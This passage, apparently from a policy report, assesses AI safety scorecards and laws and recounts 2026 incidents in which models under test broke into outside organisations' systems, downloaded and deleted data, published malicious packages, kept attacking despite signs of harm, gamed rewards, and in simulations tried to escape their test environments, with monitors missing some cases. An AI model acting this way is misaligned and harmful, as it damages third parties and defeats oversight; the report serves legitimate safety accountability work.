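OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests two days later, on 23 July. A week after that, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the prompts told the models they had no internet access.

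| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed |

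The oldest incident, which involved Opus 4.6, dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed some from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missing records while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, so the outside review helped before METR reached any findings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

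Anthropic had therefore released Opus 4.6 without knowing what an early version had done in one of the company's safety tests, because nobody had noticed the evidence in the test's records. A company can get credit for running a test even if it records the score but misses the most important thing the model did.

The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The seven runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so a working monitor would have had plenty of time to stop them.

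Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from various points with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

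Other organisations had similar problems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also disclosed that models under test had reached external organisations.

### What the companies stopped and changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work using the family of research models behind most of the attack. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage.

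Anthropic paused the hacking tests that outside partners were running on unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks it trains models on. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training.

Anthropic had already interrupted training twice that year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the later incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

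The July index had criticised both companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Weeks later, both stopped valuable work, though neither had reached a threshold that required it. The stops were much narrower than a halt to frontier development, but they show that a company can do more than it promised as well as less.

Both companies also strengthened monitoring. OpenAI's staff should now pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

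Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but new monitors that review the records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its situation as a simulation.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord calls for companies to monitor models during training as well as deployment. Scorecards could assess whether companies do this.

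### Which indicators would have flagged the weaknesses?

The table matches each known weakness with the closest criterion in the FLI Index or its survey.

| Weakness | Closest criterion | Would it have flagged the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sealed test environment had a way out | Risk Treatment | Probably not; it grades the published framework |
| OpenAI tested a dangerous model that it never meant to release | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | No; it covers only released models |
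| OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding by staff and less on tests | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Only if reviewers knew which uses the monitoring covered |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue | Survey question on emergency preparation | No; it asks about plans, staff and drills |
| Anthropic's partner left the internet connection open | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | No; it asks whether the company tests, not whether the environment is closed |
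| Anthropic's pre-release checks missed how reckless Mythos 5 could be | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | Only in part; Anthropic did test for misalignment |
| The UK institute's test let a model act on the live internet | Pre-deployment External Safety Testing | No; it asks about testers' access and independence |

The indicator on internal monitoring comes closest. Anthropic had much the same gap as OpenAI. It monitored its internal coding agents but paid less attention to tests, especially those that partners ran. A reviewer could easily have given either company a good grade after reading its description of its monitoring. Reviewers would have learned more by asking what share of all model activity, including tests and training, the monitoring covered.

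The indicator on major incidents would record the break-in only afterwards, so it helps in judging the response but gives no warning. For Meta and Google, too, the index has no indicator that directly covers whether a test was closed off from outside systems.

### Containment as a missing criterion

These incidents support the suggestion that scorecards should assess whether a company contained its tests safely, as well as whether it ran them. The current criteria may increase the danger, because they reward thorough elicitation. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages when they had more time to reason. It also found that the software and instructions it uses in public products could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A test designed to earn full credit for elicitation can therefore be far riskier than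 ordinary use of the same model.

Anthropic has admitted that it largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Suppose Heron's developer runs 100 batches of tests a year and leaves the internet connection open by mistake in 2% of them. The chance of at least one open batch is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a second person checks every batch and catches 95% of the mistakes, only 0.1% of batches go ahead with an open connection. The chance over the year falls to

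1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

A third check would reduce the risk further, provided the checks don't all fail for the same reason. For example, two firewalls give little more protection than one if both rely on the same faulty service.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a list of practices. A scorecard could turn them into questions:

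| Question | Evidence a company could publish | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone try to break out before the test? | Date of the last attempt and whether it succeeded | OpenAI's test environment |
| Did anyone check the internet connection before each test? | Share of tests with a recorded check | Anthropic's four incidents |
| Are the tasks solvable? | Share of tasks that someone has confirmed | Hugging Face |
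| Can a monitor stop a test? | Share of tests it covers; time from alert to stop | Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents |
| Do outside testers follow the same rules? | The rules and who checks them | Anthropic's partner and the UK institute |

Evaluators have to ask for results because a company may sincerely believe its environment is secure. If the Future of Life Institute had asked OpenAI in May only whether it ran hacking tests in isolation, OpenAI could have said yes. OpenAI would have found it harder to give a reassuring answer to a question about alerts and how staff responded to them.

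A company that never tests its models can't have one escape during a test, so if containment were graded separately, DeepSeek might do better than OpenAI. It would make more sense to require containment for full credit on testing, so that a company earns no credit by avoiding tests.

Containment can also make a test less informative. Meta's isolated biology tests, for instance, gave only a lower bound on what Muse Spark could do. Some hacking tests need internet access, and for those Anthropic decides with its outside testers whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond the agreed targets. Scorecards could allow such exceptions if the company explained them, instead of marking down every test that isn't completely sealed.

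### OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced that OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain because of its broader tests and its work with a range of outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This is embarrassing for the index, but the reviewers had graded evidence about GPT-5.5 that the index's staff collected by 3 June, and only people inside OpenAI knew about the warning signs from May. OpenAI's grade was also only a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

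A single incident is weak evidence about whether the grades are useful. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the grades predict accidents in testing and that they don't. If they do, a top-graded company might have a 10% chance of a serious accident each year. If they don't, it might have the same 20% chance as any other company. After one accident at the top-graded company, the probability that the grades are useless for this purpose rises from 50% to

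(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

The reader should trust the grades less, but still give them a one in three chance of being useful.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had the four highest grades for Risk Assessment, and all four disclosed that models under test had reached outside organisations. They were also the only companies for which the institute had found detailed reports of dangerous-capability tests, so the disclosures may partly reflect more testing, which creates more opportunities for accidents and for noticing them. Alibaba, whose cloud company got an F, learned what its agent ROME was doing only because of a firewall. To compare the companies fairly, graders would need to know how many tests each one ran, how many it monitored, and how many of those went wrong.

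## Do the scores measure safety, and do scorecards agree?

Scorecards can be unreliable. Other graders might give different scores for the same evidence, and different scorecards might rank the companies differently. Even if all the graders and scorecards agreed, the scores might measure something other than safety, just as two bathroom scales that both show five kilograms too many agree on the wrong weight.

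### Would other graders give the same scores?

The clearest evidence on reliability comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on promises made from July 2023 onward. It divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outsiders red team the company's models. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise. The average score was 53%.

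Two of the researchers scored every company separately and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people who guess also agree quite often. If each researcher awarded the point about 53.3% of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree by chance in

0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 50%

of cases. They therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance. The team settled the other 117 cases by discussion and blamed many of them on the vague wording of the commitments.

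OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80.0%, a difference of one indicator out of 30. The two researchers had initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so OpenAI's lead means very little.

Outsiders can't calculate how closely the FLI Index's reviewers agree, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Averaging several reviewers' grades makes the scores steadier. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and each one's grade is typically a full letter (1.0) away from what a very large panel would give. Their average would typically be off by 0.5 (1.0 ÷ √4), and a company's average across six such domains by about 0.2 (0.5 ÷ √6). The gap between two companies' averages would typically be off by about 0.3.

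On those assumptions, chance could easily explain OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind, but probably not Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta. The real errors could be larger or smaller, and may not be independent, since one reviewer can grade several domains. The institute could settle this by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

The Future of Life Institute also makes mistakes in reporting its results. Its full report gives OpenAI both a C and a C+ for the same score, so a journalist could quote it correctly and put OpenAI either level with Anthropic or one step below. The web page for the same edition gives number values only for whole letters, which can't explain how any company got a C+. Readers should rely on the numerical scores rather than the letter grades.

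Some other scorecards are easier to check. SaferAI lets readers see the reasons for every score. It doesn't have an agreement rate either, because its second pair of researchers reviewed the existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks from scratch. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own scores and see how the companies' totals change.

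The FLI Index's rankings over time provide some indirect evidence of its reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in that order since July 2025. The order below them is less stable. In December 2025, xAI came fourth, followed by Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Fortune, 2025). Eight companies appear in both that edition and the next, and the two editions rank 23 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. Three of the five reversals involve xAI. Some reversals may reflect changes in what the companies did, so 23 out of 28 probably underestimates the index's reliability.

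### Four rankings compared

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to grade what companies disclose about the data, labour and computing that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

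For each scorecard, the table below ranks only the companies in the FLI Index. A dash means the scorecard didn't cover the company.

| Company | FLI Index, July 2026 | SaferAI study of frameworks | White House commitments | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 5 | – | – | – |
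| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 | – | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | – | – | 4 |
| Mistral | 9 | – | – | 7 |

The FLI Index agrees with SaferAI on which company ranks higher in nine of ten pairs, with the White House study in five of six, and with the Transparency Index in 23 of 28. Two random rankings would agree on about half. The agreement with the White House study is weak evidence because it covers only four companies, and a random ranking would match at least five of the six pairs one time in six. The comparison with the Transparency Index covers eight companies, and a random ranking would match 23 or more of the 28 pairs less than 2% of the time.

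DeepSeek's rank differs most, at eighth of nine in the FLI Index but fourth of eight in the Transparency Index. Companies that release their models' weights, as DeepSeek does, tend to disclose more. In the Transparency Index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, so DeepSeek can earn points for describing how it built a model even if it has not tested whether the model helps people make weapons. Despite DeepSeek's rank, Wan and colleagues call it relatively opaque, along with Meta and Alibaba, and the three companies average 30 points.

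OpenAI ranks first on the White House commitments but third on transparency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments, and only they earned the point for sharing information with the government. The study of those commitments has no questions about training data or computing. OpenAI's score in the Transparency Index fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, as well as others that OpenAI didn't. One of the two exceptions was a bug bounty for AI flaws.

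SaferAI is the only one of the four to put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework commits more clearly to working out how harm could occur and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind gets more credit on scorecards that also count research and system cards. The one-point gap is small. With 65 criteria, raising a score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points, so three such increases for Google DeepMind would reverse the order.

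Two scorecards can also judge the same subject in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, whatever else the company did. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An FLI reviewer, however, called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety.

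Rankings can mislead when they leave companies out. SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, so Cohere came last with 8%, while Mistral and Z.ai, which had promised frameworks but not published them, weren't ranked. The FLI Index also grades companies without frameworks, but it leaves out IBM, which satisfied just over half of the White House indicators despite its record transparency score.

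The four scorecards are not independent of one another. The FLI Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index. All four rely mainly on what companies say about themselves, so any agreement could reflect which companies publish the most. Their evidence dates from different times between the end of 2024 and June 2026, so some disagreement is inevitable.

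### What silence reveals

The Future of Life Institute accepts that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. A company's silence about a test is better evidence that it didn't run the test when most companies that do run it publish the results. Suppose 50 out of 100 companies run a test, and 40 of them publish the results. Only ten of the 60 silent companies (17%) ran the test, so silence is fairly good evidence that a company didn't. If only ten of the 50 publish, 40 of the 90 silent companies (44%) ran it, so silence is almost no evidence.

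A company has more reason to publish a reassuring biology test than to describe how it protects its model weights. "Not Mentioned" is therefore stronger evidence that a company has not run a biology test than that its security is weak. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. The average score is given as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The lower figure must be right, because three companies scored two thirds and the other two scored at most one third each, so the average can be at most 16.7%.

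Stelling and colleagues answer the objection about silence by saying they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They add that the liability a company takes on by making detailed promises is part of being accountable. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. They also found that every indicator on protecting model weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

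These replies lead to a broader argument that safety work nobody can see can't earn the public's trust. That justifies withholding a good grade, but not concluding that the work is bad, which is how most people would read an F. Scorecards could avoid the confusion by using a separate mark for "no evidence" and keeping F for practices that graders have seen and found bad.

Outside evaluators who can see confidential evidence could fill some of the gaps, but the White House Accord may not help much. According to the Center for AI Safety, outside assessors under the accord report to a committee of the company's board, so graders would learn the results only if someone published them.

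A company can occasionally score higher because a commitment doesn't apply to it. Companies averaged 92.2% on the White House commitment to label AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and had nothing to label. The eight that did averaged 83.9%.

### False claims and tuned answers

Companies can also score too well, because neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI can verify what companies publish. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card, and a scorer reading only the framework would miss that broken promise. The draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, released in August 2025, no longer contained them.

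Stelling and colleagues also warn that their criteria assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could score well for having a threshold that is far too high, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. Because SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for every score, a company could add them all to its framework without changing anything else.

The FLI Index is harder to game because a company doesn't know what each reviewer cares about most, but this reliance on reviewers' judgment also makes its grades harder to reproduce. Fixed, published weights let outsiders check a score, but they also let companies aim for it. One compromise would be to publish the criteria but check a few of them at random through interviews, documents or unannounced tests.

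The Transparency Index has a related problem because companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put in. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the evidence themselves. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may therefore be more impressive, though the researchers may also have searched more thoroughly than some companies do when reporting on themselves.

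Changes in the criteria affect trends too. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. The addition of new companies can't fully explain the fall, because Meta's score dropped 29 points and Mistral's dropped 37. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

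Tuning can also affect benchmark scores. No company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may do well on them and still fail on new ones, so the HarmBench scores in the FLI Index could make models look safer than they are.

Even an honest, complete report may not show that a test measures the risk. In July 2025, one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to the danger it is meant to measure. Without that reasoning, a scorecard can give a company credit for careful tests that measure something else.

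### Comparing grades with behaviour

A scorecard would be more convincing if its grades predicted something the graders hadn't seen. The break-in at Hugging Face is only one case, so it can't show whether they do. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker allows a broader comparison.

The cheating results partly match the FLI Index. iAfrica reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, even though the FLI Index gives Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F.

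Google DeepMind came first on resistance to hidden instructions. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Google DeepMind therefore had one of the worst results on one test and the best on another. No single grade for the company could have predicted both results, particularly since they came from different models.

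The comparison has limits. The tracker's models came out after the FLI reviewers had given their grades, and a company's results can change quickly. In May, Gemini had done clearly worse than GPT-5.5 and Claude on a benchmark that included the same kind of attack. Gray Swan also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before release, although it says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

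*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), in the trade publication eWeek, advised treating the index as a guide to how a supplier governs itself, not as a ranking of products. That is probably the right reading for most buyers. A hospital choosing a model to handle patients' messages, for example, would want both the supplier's grade and a test of that model on that job.

### The Future of Life Institute's campaigning

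The Future of Life Institute is open about wanting to change AI policy. Its home page lists the index under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", alongside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in the July 2026 release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. When the previous grades came out, he blamed a lack of regulation, according to Fortune, and low grades help him make that case.

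The institute's main safeguard is that outsiders give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they receive, so critics can regrade the companies. But the institute picks the reviewers, and some of them campaign too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risks of AI. More importantly, the institute decides what the reviewers grade.

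Some of the indicators reflect its priorities. One gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in Information Sharing equally, each would count for 1/60 of the overall score, and going from an F to an A on both would add

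2 × 4.0 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.13.

This is too little to move a company into or out of the top group. But Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and that alone could explain Z.ai's 0.01 lead.

The Existential Safety domain has a much larger effect. The Future of Life Institute included it even though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Anthropic's average over the other five domains is about 2.9, a B-. The widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on the institute's decision to make preparation for extreme risks one sixth of the grade.

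The ranking depends far less on this domain. Allowing for rounding in the published grades, removing it would leave every company in the same place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap. Scorecards from other organisations also put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. The institute's views therefore seem to affect how harsh the grades are more than which companies do best.

Readers who think extreme risks are exaggerated could reasonably ignore the Existential Safety domain and use the others, while readers who think those risks matter most might want it to count for more. Either group can do this without distrusting the evidence, although the institute chose what evidence to collect.

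Other scorecards have possible conflicts of interest. SaferAI, for example, helped with G42's framework. Klyman began working at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised that year's transparency scores, and Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Disclosure lets readers judge these cases. The institute could offer a similar check on its index by letting critics propose a few indicators and publishing the results with and without them.

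### Are Chinese companies judged fairly?

Chinese AI companies answer to regulators more than to the public. Binding rules require them to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can lose its licence. A Chinese company may therefore report a lot of safety work to the government without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute calls a fair comparison "challenging", so it briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation.

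Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators cover voluntary schemes run by the G7, the EU and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. China isn't a member of the G7, and its companies have less to gain from promises aimed at Western governments. But with equal weights, raising a Chinese company from an F to an A on all three would add only 0.2 to its overall score. DeepSeek would still have an F, and neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta.

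The objection is weaker still for dangerous-capability tests. The institute found no binding national rules or standards in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks or specify how to assess them. Chinese companies may have to show regulators that a chatbot won't produce banned content, but that wouldn't reveal whether it could help someone make a virus. They may have tested for this privately, just as Mistral may have, but Chinese law gives graders no reason to assume they did.

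Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, under its old name, Zhipu AI. It promised to publish a safety framework and had not done so when Stelling and colleagues carried out their study. It is reasonable to judge Z.ai by a promise it chose to make, whatever the custom in China.

Reviewers also gave some credit for Chinese regulation. The institute used the same sentence for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, saying that each company's rating largely reflects the regulatory environment rather than its own leadership on safety. Shared regulation can't explain why their scores range from 0.47 to 0.88. Some Western companies ranked below Chinese ones. Mistral, which is French, came last, and the American company xAI finished behind both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

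American companies scored slightly higher than the others in the Transparency Index, mostly because they published more about matters such as their usage policies. The gap is small given how different the legal systems are, though the non-American group includes companies from Europe and Israel.

The grades are therefore a fair measure of what the public can learn about Chinese companies, but a poorer measure of how carefully those companies work. The institute could make the grades reflect that care better by asking the companies for a summary of what they submit to regulators, with secrets removed. A company that had tested for biological or hacking risks could then earn credit without adopting an American style of safety policy.

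## Have the criteria changed company conduct or the law?

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned several of the criteria into law. It is much harder to show that scorecards have changed what companies do. Some companies have improved since the first grades came out, but new laws explain many of the improvements at least as well as the grades do. The leading companies have also weakened one of their most important promises.

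### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the FLI Index. The Future of Life Institute credited it with a safety framework that gave more detail on identifying risks and on threat modelling (working out how a model could cause harm). Meta had also run more tests, internally and with outsiders. Reviewers still thought the framework inadequate on chemical and biological weapons.

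Meta's change in rank exaggerates its improvement. In December, its score was between xAI's 1.17 and DeepSeek's 1.02. With an unchanged score, Meta would still have climbed two places to fourth in July, because Z.ai came fifth with 0.88. Meta's actual July score was 1.32, a gain of between 0.15 and 0.30.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team and no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey. That loses credit on the indicator for answering and gives reviewers less evidence on other indicators, so part of the fall may reflect what xAI disclosed, not what it did.

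Five of the nine companies answered the 35 questions in 2026. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, and that the response "shows that they care". However, a company can answer the questions without making any of its models safer.

### Weaker promises to pause

Some safety frameworks used to commit a company to pause, alone if necessary, when a model came close to a dangerous threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have weakened or dropped this promise:

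- Anthropic replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a commitment to consider one, depending on what competitors do. It made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in a way that lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
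- Meta also backed away from its commitments, though the institute's summary gives no details.

These are the reviewers' judgements, and the summary quotes little from the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues similarly found, in their own comparison of frameworks, that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

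One reasonable argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But if three companies each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep their promises forever without anyone pausing.

The calls for restraint in 2026 had much the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute noted that each proposal required companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. The proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

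The retreat drew little penalty in the index. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the company's Safety Frameworks grade rose in that edition. The domain has four indicators, so other strengths could easily outweigh a broken promise.

### Did the scorecards cause any change?

Tegmark made the most direct claim, telling Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He chairs the organisation that publishes the index, and the article gives no example of a decision the survey changed. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They conclude only that public assessment "may" encourage improvement.

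SaferAI's help with G42's framework is the clearest link between a rater and a company's policy. It shows that a rater can influence a company by advising it, but not that a low score would have had the same effect.

The law is another strong explanation for why the frameworks became fuller. California began requiring companies to publish a framework on 1 January 2026, between the last two editions of the index. The Future of Life Institute itself noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies may also have responded to customers, their own staff or the growing abilities of their models.

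One way to separate these explanations is to look at companies and criteria under less legal pressure. Z.ai has appeared in all four editions and DeepSeek in three, and neither has published a safety framework. No company had run an uplift trial on its graded flagship model by June 2026, and the American state laws don't require one. This suggests that bad grades alone have a limited effect on what companies do, although Chinese companies like Z.ai and DeepSeek may care less about an American scorecard.

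SaferAI's ratings would allow a better test because they come with suggested improvements. A researcher could count how many suggestions appear in the next version of each framework, then check how often companies made comparable changes that nobody had suggested. The case for influence would be much stronger if a company adopted unusual wording from SaferAI that no law required.

### Where the laws came from

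The influence of scorecards on legislation is also hard to find. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with the legislature's reasons for passing it, which don't mention scorecards. The legislature credits a state working group and observes that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but it considers voluntary reporting too inconsistent.

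Lawmakers and scorecard publishers therefore both seem to have drawn on the companies' own promises. The law also influences the scorecards. In its grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute matches its indicators to the European Code of Practice and to state laws where it can.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging, because the three laws share most of their definitions and structure (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI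 Safety Law*, 2026).

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the legal duties began a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

| Law | Who must comply | Start | Penalties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Commission can request information, seek access to a model or have it recalled |
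| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York |
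| Chinese rules | AI companies operating in China | Already in force | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; loss of licence |

The American thresholds count later training as well as the original run. Suppose Heron's developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so all three state laws could apply. Without the reinforcement learning, the model would exceed only the European threshold.

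The European threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

The American fines are small for the companies they apply to. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns more than $500 million a year. A fine of 5% of turnover, which Chinese law allows, would cost the same company more than $25 million.

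### Which criteria are now law?

The laws cover some criteria much better than others:

| Criterion | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Full risk assessment before a model goes on the market | Publish how the company sets and assesses thresholds; summarise results for each new model | Same as California | Security assessment before release, with no national standard for frontier risks |
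| Elicitation | Part of the Code's standard for full evaluations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No frontier standard |
| External testing | Provides for independent external evaluations | Publish how the company uses outside assessors and how far they were involved | Same as California | No frontier standard |
| Audit | Company reports to the EU's AI Office | None required | Independent audit every year | No frontier standard |
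| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours | 72 hours | Duty to report unlawful content and misuse |

In all three states, a developer has to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

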